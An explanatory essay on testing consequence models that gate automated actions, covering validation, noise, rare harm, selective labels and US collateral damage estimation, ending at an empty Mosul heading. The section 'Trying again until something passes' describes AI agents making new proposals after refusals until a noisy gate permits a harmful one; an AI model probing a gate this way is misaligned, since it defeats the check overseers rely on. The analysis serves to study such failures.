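# Testing the models that predict harm before an automated system is allowed to act

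## What a consequence model is and how its errors become wrong permissions

A consequence model is any method for predicting the effects of an action before a person or a machine carries it out. It can be a printed table, a system of physical equations or a neural network. Armed forces use consequence models to estimate how many civilians an air strike will harm. Environmental regulators use them to estimate how much pollution a new factory will add to its surroundings, and software engineers have begun to use them to check the actions that AI systems propose. In each setting, a rule called the gate turns the prediction into permission or refusal. Most gates compare the prediction with a threshold, the level or probability of harm above which the gate refuses the action or sends the decision to someone with more authority.

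Military commanders, permit officials and the agencies that write environmental impact statements (official forecasts of a project's effects on its surroundings) make the final decision themselves. Many satellite operators also do so when they receive a collision warning, but software steers some satellites on its own. Software also decides alone whether a wind turbine stops for an approaching bird, whether an AI agent's next click goes ahead and whether a robot carries out a planned movement.

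A town council's rule for outdoor concerts has the same parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the council licenses a concert only if the music will stay at or below 65 decibels at the nearest bedroom window. An official enters the power of the loudspeakers and their distance from the house into a spreadsheet, which predicts the sound level. The spreadsheet is the consequence model, 65 decibels is the threshold, and the licensing rule is the gate. If the spreadsheet predicts 62 decibels but the music reaches 70 because a brick wall behind the stage reflects sound towards the house, the council has issued a false permit, meaning that it allowed an action whose real harm exceeded the threshold. If the spreadsheet predicts 68 decibels for a concert that an earth bank would have kept to 60, the council's refusal is a false block.

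Measurement specialists have other names for these two mistakes. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) for people who inspect goods and instruments, calls the chance of accepting an item that fails its specification the "consumer's risk" and the chance of rejecting a good item the "producer's risk". Each risk is named after whoever bears the loss, which here means the neighbours who lose sleep after a false permit or the organiser who loses a concert after a false block.

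### Verification, validation and calibration

Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. An official who enters 20 metres, then 40, and sees the prediction fall by 6 decibels has verified a small part of the spreadsheet. Verification checks that a model computes what its designers meant it to compute, and it can be done without a concert. To validate the model, the official has to measure the sound at the nearest house during a concert and compare the reading with the prediction. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model", so how much error is acceptable depends on the use. A spreadsheet that is off by 4 decibels may be accurate enough for choosing between two fields but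 useless for enforcing a limit.

A model is well calibrated if its predictions match what people observe. For example, out of 100 concerts given a 10% chance of breaking the noise limit, about 10 break it. Calibrating a model means adjusting it until its predictions match. If the meter keeps reading 3 decibels above the spreadsheet's predictions, the official adds 3 decibels to them.

A good match between prediction and measurement establishes less than the word "validated" suggests, according to Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They argued that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, because proof is possible only in a closed system, such as formal logic, where nothing outside the stated premises can interfere. A groundwater model is open because modellers know its inputs only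 in part, its grid averages away fine detail, and the measurements used to test it depend on assumptions of their own. They give the example of a woman who promises to stay at home and work on a paper if it rains. If it rains and she is out because her mother has died, her statement was incomplete rather than false. If a visitor finds her at home working on another day, it would be a mistake to conclude that it is raining. Similarly, a model can pass a test even though its central idea is wrong, or fail for reasons unrelated to that idea.

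Two errors may also cancel. Suppose the loudspeakers' data sheet overstates their output by 3 decibels, while the spreadsheet leaves out a wall that adds 3. The prediction is correct, but the official cannot see why. If the organiser then hires loudspeakers with an accurate data sheet, every prediction will be 3 decibels too low.

Oreskes and colleagues therefore treat a match as confirmation, which comes in degrees. More matches in more varied conditions make it more likely that the model's basic picture is right. They were sceptical of hydrologists' common practice of tuning a model on one half of their data and "verifying" it on the other. The second comparison usually goes badly, so the modeller tunes again, and the second half becomes part of the calibration data. They also cited a review of five post-audits of groundwater models. A post-audit compares a model's predictions with what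 later happened, and none of the five models had predicted accurately. Either the modellers had the basic picture wrong or conditions changed in ways they had not foreseen, and in several cases they had calibrated on records too short to contain the range of natural conditions. Five studies of one kind of model are a small sample, but they tested what matters, which is how accurately a tuned model predicts years outside its calibration data.

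Other modellers did not accept that validation is impossible. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors considered it essential, some considered it impossible, and some held that a model can only be invalidated. Much of the disagreement is about what "valid" means. Oreskes and her co-authors are right if it means "true", but a model can be valid in the narrower sense of being accurate within a stated tolerance for a stated use. Their reply was that somebody still has to decide whether the use and the tolerance are the right ones. A gate needs only the narrower sense, because it can work with a false model if the predictions are accurate enough near the threshold and for the kind of action being assessed.

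The second of those conditions is hard to check. The National Research Council illustrates why with the task of predicting how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres when the only tower available is 60 metres high. Experimenters time drops from 10 to 50 metres, use the times to calibrate the strength of gravity in the model, and then predict a drop from 60 metres. The prediction matches the measured time, so the validation experiment succeeds, but there is no formal way to say how much confidence it lends to the prediction for 100 metres. Predicting the fall of a softball, which nobody has dropped, is harder still. Its size and density lie between those of balls already tested, but its surface is different, and the model's single friction constant may not suit it. How to widen the uncertainty for such cases is an open research question. An automated system that proposes new actions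 constantly submits untested cases like this to its gate.

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing the risk of faulty models, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI models, which the regulators considered too new and too quickly changing. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), this leaves bankers to work things out for themselves.

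### Testing a part, a prediction or a decision

A test of the concert spreadsheet can cover a single component, as when a technician measures the loudspeakers in a yard with no house nearby. The National Research Council recommends starting with such parts, because they are simple and their data are inexpensive, and then working up to the complete system. It also recommends calibrating at the lowest level that supplies the necessary data, because several causes mix at higher levels and a tester can't tell which one produced the error. But a spreadsheet made of well-tested parts can still predict badly if it leaves out something that matters, such as the brick wall, and no component test would reveal the omission.

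To test the whole prediction, the meter has to be at the bedroom window and measure the same quantity that the gate uses. The National Research Council warns that a model may estimate the average stress in a structure well and the maximum stress badly, so a single statement about its accuracy cannot cover both. Similarly, a spreadsheet that is right about the average noise level over an evening may be wrong about the loudest minute. It also helps to compare the model with a simple baseline. In Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of the National Weather Service's forecasts of the next day's high were within 6 degrees Fahrenheit, while 90% of forecasts that just repeated the current day's high were within 14. That comparison was easy because a new outcome arrives every day, but few consequence models can be checked that often.

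A test of the decision counts false permits and false blocks. That count can differ sharply from what the accuracy of the prediction would suggest. A spreadsheet that is wrong by 10 decibels about folk evenings at 40 decibels never causes a wrong decision, because they are under the 65-decibel limit either way. If most organisers plan their concerts to come in just under that limit, a spreadsheet that is wrong by only 2 decibels will cause many wrong decisions. The decision also depends on things outside the model, such as where the council sets the limit and how often an organiser may reapply.

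### Noise and bias

In another invented example, a gate refuses any action with a predicted harm above 10 units. Someone proposes an action whose true harm would be 15. The model does not systematically predict too high or too low, so half of its predictions for such an action fall above 15 and half below. The predictions are noisy, though, with a log-normal error whose geometric standard deviation is 2. This means the error multiplies the true value instead of adding to it, and about two predictions in three land between half and twice the true value (7.5 and 30).

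The gate wrongly permits this action whenever the predicted harm is 10 or less. On the logarithmic scale, 10 lies ln(15/10)/ln 2 = 0.58 standard deviations below the true harm of 15, and a normal distribution has about 28% of its mass below that point. The gate therefore permits the action about 28% of the time, even though its true harm is 50% above the limit. The same noise makes the gate refuse an action with a true harm of 7, which is within the limit, about 30% of the time.

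If the model also underestimates harm, so that its typical prediction is half the true value, predictions for the same action centre on 7.5. That is already under the limit, and the gate permits the action about 66% of the time. More data can expose this bias and calibration can remove it, but noise is harder to remove. The usual defence against noise is what the OIML guide calls a guard band, a gap between the real limit and a stricter one that the inspector applies. To bring the 28% false-permit rate from noise alone down to 5%, the gate would have to refuse every action with a prediction above 4.8. It would then refuse an action with a true harm of 5, half the real limit, 52% of the time instead of 16%. With a noisy model, a stricter limit reduces false permits but increases false blocks, and only a better model reduces both.

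All this assumes that the gate bases its decision on a predicted amount of harm. If it uses a probability instead, noise can have a different effect. For satellites, for example, high uncertainty about position can lower the computed probability of a collision.

### Trying again until something passes

An organiser who may reapply after a refusal has several chances to benefit from an error. Some AI agents likewise propose another step after each refusal. Suppose an agent makes five proposals in turn, each of which would do a harm of 15, and the unbiased but noisy model errs independently on each. The probability that all five are refused is 0.72 to the fifth power, or 19%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 81%, up from 28% for a single proposal. With the model that predicts half the true harm, it is above 99%.

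That figure assumes the model's errors are independent. If the model makes the same error on all five proposals, the chance stays at 28%, the same as for one try. But shared errors can make many systems fail at once. The National Research Council illustrates this with two stockpiles of weapons. In the first, the manufacturing process produces 10% duds, and in the second, there is a 10% chance that the science behind the design is wrong. Any single weapon is equally likely to fail in either stockpile, but in the second they all work or they all fail. Similarly, if a thousand agents rely on one model with a blind spot, they will all fail in the same cases.

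Asking the model again about the same proposal is different from making a new proposal. If the noise is fresh on every run and the gate follows the majority of five runs, the 28% falls to about 14%. Voting does not help if the model returns the same number every time. With the biased model, majority voting raises the 66% to about 78%, because it makes the more likely answer even more likely. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) formally separates repeated checking from making new proposals. Its theorem on repeated checking covers independent runs on one fixed candidate, but not drawing new candidates, which is a search policy. It adds that a learned judge needs separate evidence that it tends towards the right answer, because repeated agreement does not show this.

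The same effect has been measured in programming. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write solutions to short programming tasks until one passed the tests provided, then ran the accepted solutions through a much larger set of hidden tests. They drew 200 solutions per task and scored every possible cap on the number of attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution, a penalty of up to 8 for a faulty one that had passed, and nothing if no solution passed. Even when the scoring ignored computing time, the best cap was often fewer than ten attempts, and with a high enough penalty it could be zero. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be the hard ones, and on those a solution that finally passes is more likely to have faults the tests miss. Weaker models produced such false passes more often than stronger ones.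 The models date from 2024, so the exact caps are a poor guide to today's systems, but newer models would still face a limit because more attempts cannot make the tests any better at telling a good solution from a bad one.

### Rare harm

Most actions that reach a gate are harmless, which makes a poor predictor look good. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful. The predictor flags 60% of the harmful actions (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

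| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gate refuses | 12 | 10 |
| Gate permits | 8 | 970 |

The consequence model is right in 982 of 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 98%, but 8 of the 20 harmful actions go ahead. A gate that permitted everything would also score 98%, because the other 980 actions are harmless.

When an event is rare, a forecaster can be highly accurate and still miss many of the cases that matter. In the spring of 1884, the American forecaster John Finley issued 2,803 predictions of whether tornadoes would form. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Rare and severe event forecast verification*, reproduce his results: 28 tornadoes predicted, 23 missed, 72 false alarms, and 2,680 correct predictions of no tornado. He was right 96.6% of the time, but predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time without warning anyone. For people who needed a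 warning, the more useful measure was recall, the share of actual tornadoes he predicted, which was 55%.

The reported error rate depends on the choice of denominator. In the invented example, 8 of the 978 permitted actions are harmful, which is 0.8%, and 8 of the 20 harmful actions were permitted, which is 40%. Both figures are correct, so a developer could publish only the first without saying anything false. Measuring recall precisely also takes many harmful cases, because harmless ones don't count towards it. If a test contains 20 harmful cases and the model catches 12, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from 36% to 81%, however many harmless cases the test also contains.

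### An unsound model

So far the model has been a sound method with errors scattered around it. The method itself may be broken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

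P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

The upright bar means "given that the model is". Suppose a model estimates the risk of harm at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The first product is 0.99 in a million and the second is 10 in a million. The total risk is therefore about eleven in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model is wrong. A gate with a threshold of five in a million would permit the action if it used only the model's estimate, even though the total risk is above the threshold.

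Under the same assumptions, the total risk cannot fall below ten in a million, even if the model puts the risk at zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites an extreme example, in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small carries almost no information about the risk, because any doubt about the physics far outweighs it. Adding a second, independent argument that also has a 1% chance of being unsound lowers the minimum total risk to one in ten million, because the chance that both arguments are unsound is only one in 10,000.

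Doubt about a model tends to raise a risk estimate that is nearly zero, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt could just as well lower a middling estimate. Correcting for this doubt matters only when the stated risk is tiny, and would change a stated 10% to something like 10.001%.

The evidence cited for a 1% chance that a model is unsound is mostly indirect. It includes an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals give, and studies in which hospital staff got 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Two historical cases are closer to the kind of model at issue. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected a reaction in lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached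 a Japanese fishing boat and one fisherman died. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, a safety analysis put the risk of one kind of catastrophe at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. It did have a gap, which two other researchers found and repaired after the collider had run for five years. The conclusion survived because the repaired estimate was even lower, but the collider had been approved on the flawed argument.

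The weak point of the formula is the chance of harm if the model is unsound. Nobody has a good way to estimate it, as Ord and colleagues concede, and the second product is proportional to it. Lowering the estimate from one in a thousand to one in 100,000 cuts that product from 10 in a million to 0.1 in a million, and the total from about 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying overconfident permits than for calculating the correct probability of harm.

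### Selective outcomes

All of these errors would be easier to correct if every prediction could be checked against its outcome, but a gate prevents that. The council can measure the concerts it allowed, but it will never learn how loud the others would have been. Statisticians call this gap the selective labels problem, a name from Lakkaraju and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the record for someone in detention lacks the outcomes that a risk-assessment tool is supposed to predict.

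In the table of 1,000 actions, an auditor sees only the bottom row, 978 permitted actions of which 8 did harm. The 22 refusals may have contained 22 harmful actions or none, so the model's recall could be anywhere from zero to 73%. An engineer who retrains the model on the record of permitted actions finds harm in 0.8% of cases, although the true rate is 2%. That record also omits the kinds of harm that the old model caught, so the new model may learn to permit them.

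Recalibration can go wrong in a less obvious way when a person can reject actions before they happen. Suppose actions with a predicted harm of 8 do average 8, but an experienced officer reviews them and rejects half without recording why. The approved half averages 5, and the rejected half would have averaged 11. An auditor who compares 8 with 5 concludes that the model overestimates harm and scales all its predictions down by three eighths. An action with a predicted harm of 14 now scores 8.75, which falls below a limit of 10. If software later applies the corrected model without the officer, it will issue false permits that the original model would have prevented.

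*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this case mathematically. When the decision maker saw something that isn't in the record, the data give only a range for how well an algorithm would perform. A single estimate requires assuming that the record contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of going ahead. Human decisions tend to violate the first assumption. A purely automatic gate can satisfy it because the gate's prediction is recorded, but violates the second because it blocks every case above the threshold.

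Old records can support a case for tightening a gate much more easily than a case for loosening it. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working with a company that wanted to automate small loans. Repayment records showed whether the software was right when it was stricter than the loan officers, but there were no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the software would have made. He shows that the uncertainty about a new system is proportional to the share of cases that the old one refused and the new one would allow. If that share is 10 in every 100, the new system's number of false permits per 100 cases could fall anywhere within a range of 10.

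Statisticians can narrow the gap by using differences between decision makers. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would detain, so more outcomes can be observed. Closing the gap takes an experiment in which some refused actions go ahead. A lender can afford a few bad loans to get the data, but the same experiment with an air strike or a power plant would cause the harm the gate is meant to prevent.

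## How US forces estimate civilian harm before a strike

Before an air or artillery strike, US forces estimate the likely harm to civilians and civilian buildings, a step they call collateral damage estimation (CDE). Analysts rely mostly on printed tables and distances measured on aerial images, and they can do the arithmetic on a pocket calculator. The most detailed public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015). An earlier edition, issued in 2009 under the same title, replaced a manual and a separate no-strike policy from 2007.

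The military has issued newer versions, including 3160.01D in 2021, but has not made them public. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites version 3160.01E, from July 2024, and divides the analysis into the same five levels. The limits and exclusions may still have changed since 2015.

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It sets no number for "excessive", so a commander has to judge, with the help of an estimate of civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow other considerations, such as the risk to friendly troops, to outweigh the estimate, and they do not accept it as the sole reason for delaying a strike on a lawful target. The estimate mainly determines how senior the person approving the strike must be.

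### Five questions and five levels

The method starts with five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected sites or dangerous materials within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method reduce the damage and still achieve the aim? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause? And is that harm excessive, or does a more senior commander have to decide?

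Analysts work through these questions in five levels.

| Level | What the analyst assumes | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10% probability of a serious wound |
| 2 | Some precision-guided weapon | Same |
| 3 | A particular warhead and way of delivering it | Same |
| 4 | Further restrictions on use, with nearby civilians indoors | Under 1% structural damage to nearby buildings |
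| 5 | The same plan, with a count of expected casualties | The casualty cut-off value |

At each of the first four levels, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian sites inside it. If there are none, the result is low, the analysis ends, and the method supports a strike under that level's restrictions. If there are any, the result is high and the analyst moves to the next level, where a narrower choice of weapon or method usually gives a smaller hazard area. The analysis can end with a high result only at level 5. Some targets need a level 5 count regardless of the results at earlier levels, including buildings with both a military and a civilian use and places where the enemy is using civilians as human shields.

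A "low" result means different amounts of risk at different levels. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a low result at level 1 as the lowest probability of collateral damage, and a low result at level 4 as a slightly elevated risk. At level 5, low means only that the estimate does not exceed the cut-off value. If the cut-off is ten, a strike that will probably kill or injure ten civilians counts as low.

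If the estimate of harm is too high, the analyst discusses other options with the planners who choose the weapons, then estimates again. They are searching for a plan that passes, much as an AI agent does when it keeps making proposals after a gate blocks them. But each new plan changes the strike itself, so a later low estimate can reflect a real reduction in harm. The search cannot correct an error that all the plans share. If the analyst's map leaves out an occupied house, every plan will look safer than it is.

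### Drawing the hazard area

For each weapon, a table gives a collateral effects radius, the distance within which the risk to civilians is above the limit. The analyst measures this radius from the aimpoint or the edge of the target, and the ground it covers is the collateral hazard area. If the nearest civilian site is at least one radius away, the estimate of civilian harm is low.

The radius has to allow for two kinds of error. Delivery error arises because weapons do not land exactly where people aim them, and target location error arises because people do not know exactly where the target is. The tables express each as the distance that covers 90% of cases, abbreviated CE90 for delivery (circular error) and TLE90 for location. The total error, TE90, is the root of the sum of their squares:

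TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

In a hypothetical case with a delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres, the total error is √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. Adding the two would give 14 metres, but that assumes both are large at once and in the same direction, which is unlikely if they are independent. If they share a cause, the true total could be anywhere up to 14 metres. Because the tables' error figures cover 90% of cases, about one weapon in ten will land farther from the target than the total error, even when everything works as designed.

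The tables combine this total error with the reach of the weapon's effects. At levels 1 to 3, the limit is a less than 10% chance of serious injury from a wound for a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. This limit applies to each person's risk, so it doesn't cap the number of people hurt. If 100 people each faced a 9% risk, all would be within the limit, but on average nine would be seriously wounded. Because the tables allow for error, most people just outside the hazard area face a risk below the limit.

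At level 4 the limit concerns buildings, because the main danger to people indoors is the structure collapsing on them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give this limit in one passage as less than 1% "fractional structural damage", which is an amount of damage, and elsewhere as less than a 1% probability of such damage. A house that was certain to lose half a percent of its structure would meet the first limit but fail the second. Anyone validating the level 4 tables would first have to decide which of the two to measure.

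Experiments can measure how the risk of injury falls with distance, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In France, the Defence Staff decides what probability of death or injury to accept for civilians, according to *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by CICDE, the French forces' joint doctrine centre. It gives 0.1%, 1% and 10% as examples. Two analysts with identical data on a weapon could therefore correctly draw very different hazard areas if they were given different limits. The US limits are also a choice, made for war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not apply the method to live-fire training because it allows more risk than they would accept there.

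### Counting casualties at level 5

When the first four levels cannot produce a low result, the analyst estimates a number of casualties. For each building or outdoor site that the hazard area touches, the calculation is:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

To find the affected area, the analyst estimates the fraction of the site inside the hazard area, to the nearest 5%, and multiplies it by the floor area of all storeys. The population density, in people per 1,000 square feet, comes from a regional table with day, night and special-event figures for each type of site, such as homes, schools and hospitals. The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area counted as casualties. It is either 1.0, for outdoor sites and buildings that reach into the inner half of the radius, or 0.25, for buildings that only the outer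 half touches. The analyst adds up the casualties for all the sites, includes any human shields and any casualties that specialists expect from hazards such as a chemical release, and rounds the total up to a whole number.

A hypothetical apartment block 100 feet long, 40 feet wide and three storeys high has a floor area of 12,000 square feet. If a quarter of it lies in the hazard area, 3,000 square feet are affected. If the table gives 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 10 by night, the affected part holds 12 people by day and 30 by night. If only the outer half of the radius reaches the block, multiplying by the factor of 0.25 gives 3 casualties by day and 7.5 by night, rounded up to 8. With a cut-off value of 5, the result is low, provided the attack takes place by day.

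If one corner of the block lay just inside the inner half of the radius, the factor for the building would become 1.0 and the estimates would rise to 12 and 30, both far above the cut-off. An error of a metre or two on the image could put the corner on the wrong side of that boundary. Errors in the density table also change the estimates proportionally. If the block holds twice as many people by day as the table assumes, the daytime estimate should have been 6 instead of 3, and the low result was a false permit.

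The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that nobody can predict precisely where civilians will be, and that analysts must never present the estimate as a precise "casualty count". Commanders must also hear about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any measures to reduce the harm. But the worksheet gives one number for each time of day, without a margin of error, and the analyst compares that number with the cut-off. An estimate of 5 therefore gets the same result whether the true number could easily be 15 or is very unlikely to be more than 6.

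### When an estimate exceeded the cut-off

The threshold at level 5 was called the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value, or NCV. The Secretary of Defense or the president set it for each operation, and if they did not, the regional commander could. Under the 2015 instruction, an estimate above the NCV made the target "CDE 5 High", and the strike needed approval from the secretary or the president unless they had delegated that authority.

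Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, told the trade publication Defense Daily how the practice of setting a threshold began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, the crew of an armed drone had the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in view, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were not civilians. Some months later, by Gersten's account, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to agree on numerical limits in advance, partly so that commanders could cite them in answer to such objections and proceed with strikes.

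The civilian casualty estimate at which a planned strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or someone higher varied widely between two wars, according to *Guest Post*, an article by the law professor Gregory McNeal for the legal website Lawfare. The threshold was 30 in Iraq around 2005 and one in Afghanistan around 2010. Commanders could approve strikes with estimates below the threshold.

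For much of the Obama administration, the casualty cut-off for most targets was zero, according to Defense Daily. Because analysts round the total up, even an estimate of a tenth of a casualty becomes one and exceeds that limit. The result then depends much more on whether anyone is in the hazard area than on whether the formula counts them correctly.

The higher authority's refusal rate is harder to establish. Gersten recalled asking General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, for permission to exceed the limit, and said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". If that is accurate, the approval requirement almost never blocked his requests. It may still have prevented strikes for which officers thought the case was too weak to put to a general, but those would have left no record because nobody requested them.

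The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found such values "either effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replied that setting a number at least forces people to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, saw strong evidence that lower values lead to better outcomes for civilians. He gave no figures, and comparing campaigns would not show whether he was right, because commanders allowed higher values for more important targets. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a value of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives the enemy more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, doubted the threshold because he did not trust the estimates behind it.

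The 2018 change removed the value, a standard term, from the doctrine, but predicted harm still affects who can approve a strike. Former military practitioners writing for Just Security, an online forum on law and security, explained that this authority still depends on how many civilian casualties the rules of engagement tolerate. In their example, the earlier system might have required a one-star general to approve a strike estimated to kill two civilians.

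### What the military validates

The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, which works for all the US armed services, produces the tables of radii every year from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models. It also validates the tools and methods used to calculate the radii, and it accredits software that estimates how much walls or terrain will shield a building. Accreditation is an official finding that a tool is good enough for a particular use. It matters here because ordinary line-of-sight software may not reproduce how a weapon behaves. But analysts may also judge shielding by hand, and anything they judge to be shielded is excluded from the casualty estimate.

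This is serious work, but it covers only one component of the model. The weapons data can show how far fragments fly and how blast damages a wall, but not how many people are behind the wall on a given evening.

That number comes from density tables that use data from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make their own targeting staff responsible for keeping the tables standard, but a standard table can repeat the same error everywhere it is used. Garlasco told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures when he worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, which biased the estimates. Analysts should replace the table with current intelligence where they have it, such as observations of when people enter and leave a building. It is disputed whether anyone then compares the casualty estimates with actual casualties.

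The military also tests its analysts. The Joint Targeting School teaches the method in five days and requires 80% on both a practical and a written examination. Students who fail either one must repeat the whole course. NATO schools and schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same course material. The examinations test only whether students apply the method correctly, so they cannot reveal a fault in the method itself, and well-trained analysts in all these countries would reproduce any fault it has.

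The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that neither analysts nor commanders should treat the resulting values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data".

### What the method leaves out

They also list what the method does not cover. It assumes that every weapon works as designed, so it does not account for malfunctions. It leaves out unknown delivery errors and changes that a pilot or gunner makes on the spot. It does not count people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. It also excludes secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off stored weapons or fuel, because nobody can predict them consistently.

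The tables assume rolling ground and soft soil. On flat, open terrain the true radius can be significantly larger than the published one, and desert, jungle and hard ground can also change a weapon's effects. Commanders are supposed to take this into account, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff provide no correction factor. The procedure exempts whole classes of weapon, including tank guns and many aircraft guns. The danger from these guns comes mainly from where the rounds land, but the radius describes the effects of an explosion.

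These omissions make the estimate too low more often than too high. Including passers-by and secondary explosions could only raise it. A malfunction might spare someone if the bomb fails to explode, but it can also send the weapon into a building the analyst never considered.

Estimates also go out of date. Images of the area should be no more than 90 days old, though a commander may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign that nearby civilian sites have changed. But displaced families can fill a building in a single night without changing how it looks from above.

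### Cautious and less cautious assumptions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the method conservative, and several of its rules are. The tables round radii up. For a guided warhead, they use the error of the least accurate guidance system it might have. Analysts may not ignore a building because it is small, unless it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen. If nobody knows whether people at a target are there willingly, the analyst counts them as protected civilians. In a building with both military and civilian uses, everyone in the affected part counts as a civilian casualty unless intelligence provides more specific information.

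Other rules are less cautious. For unguided bombs, the tables use the average error of the aircraft type instead of the worst. If the analyst can't tell how a nearby house is built, the tables use an average value for its blast resistance, although the house may be weaker.

The most influential assumption is probably the one at level 4, that civilians near the target are indoors, where walls give them some protection from fragments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defend it by arguing that nobody can predict where people on the move will be, so planners can only protect what they can see or know about. If planners expect a crowd, as at a football match or a parade, they have to count it at level 5. But the estimate then depends on what planners know. A man crossing the street unobserved doesn't affect the result, even though he is in more danger than the people in the houses on either side.

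A blast can also tear debris from a building and throw it at people. Field observers have found this to be a significant hazard to civilians, but according to the 2015 instruction, the effects of such debris "have not been characterized". The level 4 limit is therefore based on damage from the blast itself and doesn't account for debris.

It is therefore hard to say whether the method as a whole tends to overestimate or underestimate harm, and only a comparison with real outcomes could settle the question. Caution about one quantity does not make up for an omission elsewhere. For example, adding a few metres to a radius protects people in the next house, but not a family that nobody knew was inside the target.

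### Wrong targets and hurried estimates

The estimate assumes that planners have identified the target correctly. In a footnote to the first of the five questions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. The CDE analyst only confirms that someone else has identified the target, and stops if nobody has. If the identification is wrong, the analyst can correctly draw a hazard area around the wrong house. The calculation may even hide the mistake, because it does not count the occupants of a purely military target unless intelligence has revealed human shields there. If a family home is mistaken for a command post, the estimate therefore leaves out the family inside.

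McNeal reports that civilian casualties occurred in fewer than 1% of the planned Central Command operations that followed the method for estimating civilian harm. Failed identification caused 70% of those incidents, and weapon malfunctions caused 22%. In the other 8%, commanders had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate.

These three shares add up to 100%, so no incident was attributed to a strike in which the target was right and the weapon worked but the estimate was too low. Either the model never failed in that way, which would be surprising given its stated exclusions, or those who classified the incidents missed such failures or put them under another heading. The low overall rate also depends on how reliably the military discovers civilian deaths. McNeal drew on interviews and on released and leaked documents, and he made his conclusion conditional on the statistics being accurate.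 Even so, if misidentification accounts for about 70% of the incidents, a better model of blast and fragments would prevent only a minority of them.

His figures also cover only planned strikes. When a target may soon disappear or troops are under fire, the people on the scene can make a quicker estimate, known as field CDE. A pilot, an artillery observer or a soldier who directs aircraft from the ground usually makes the estimate and reports it by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. They want someone in the chain of approval to be a certified analyst, and they normally do not allow the level 4 analysis in the field. The method does not restrict self-defence. The practitioners at Just Security consider field estimates useful in such situations but acknowledge that civilians are in the greatest danger when there is little time to deliberate. McNeal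 recounts that one special operations task force in Afghanistan noticed this pattern in its own record, where civilian casualties were more likely when aircraft struck walled compounds in support of troops on the ground. Its commander restricted such strikes, and the number of incidents fell sharply.

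## The 2017 Mosul strike and the missing comparison of estimates with outcomes

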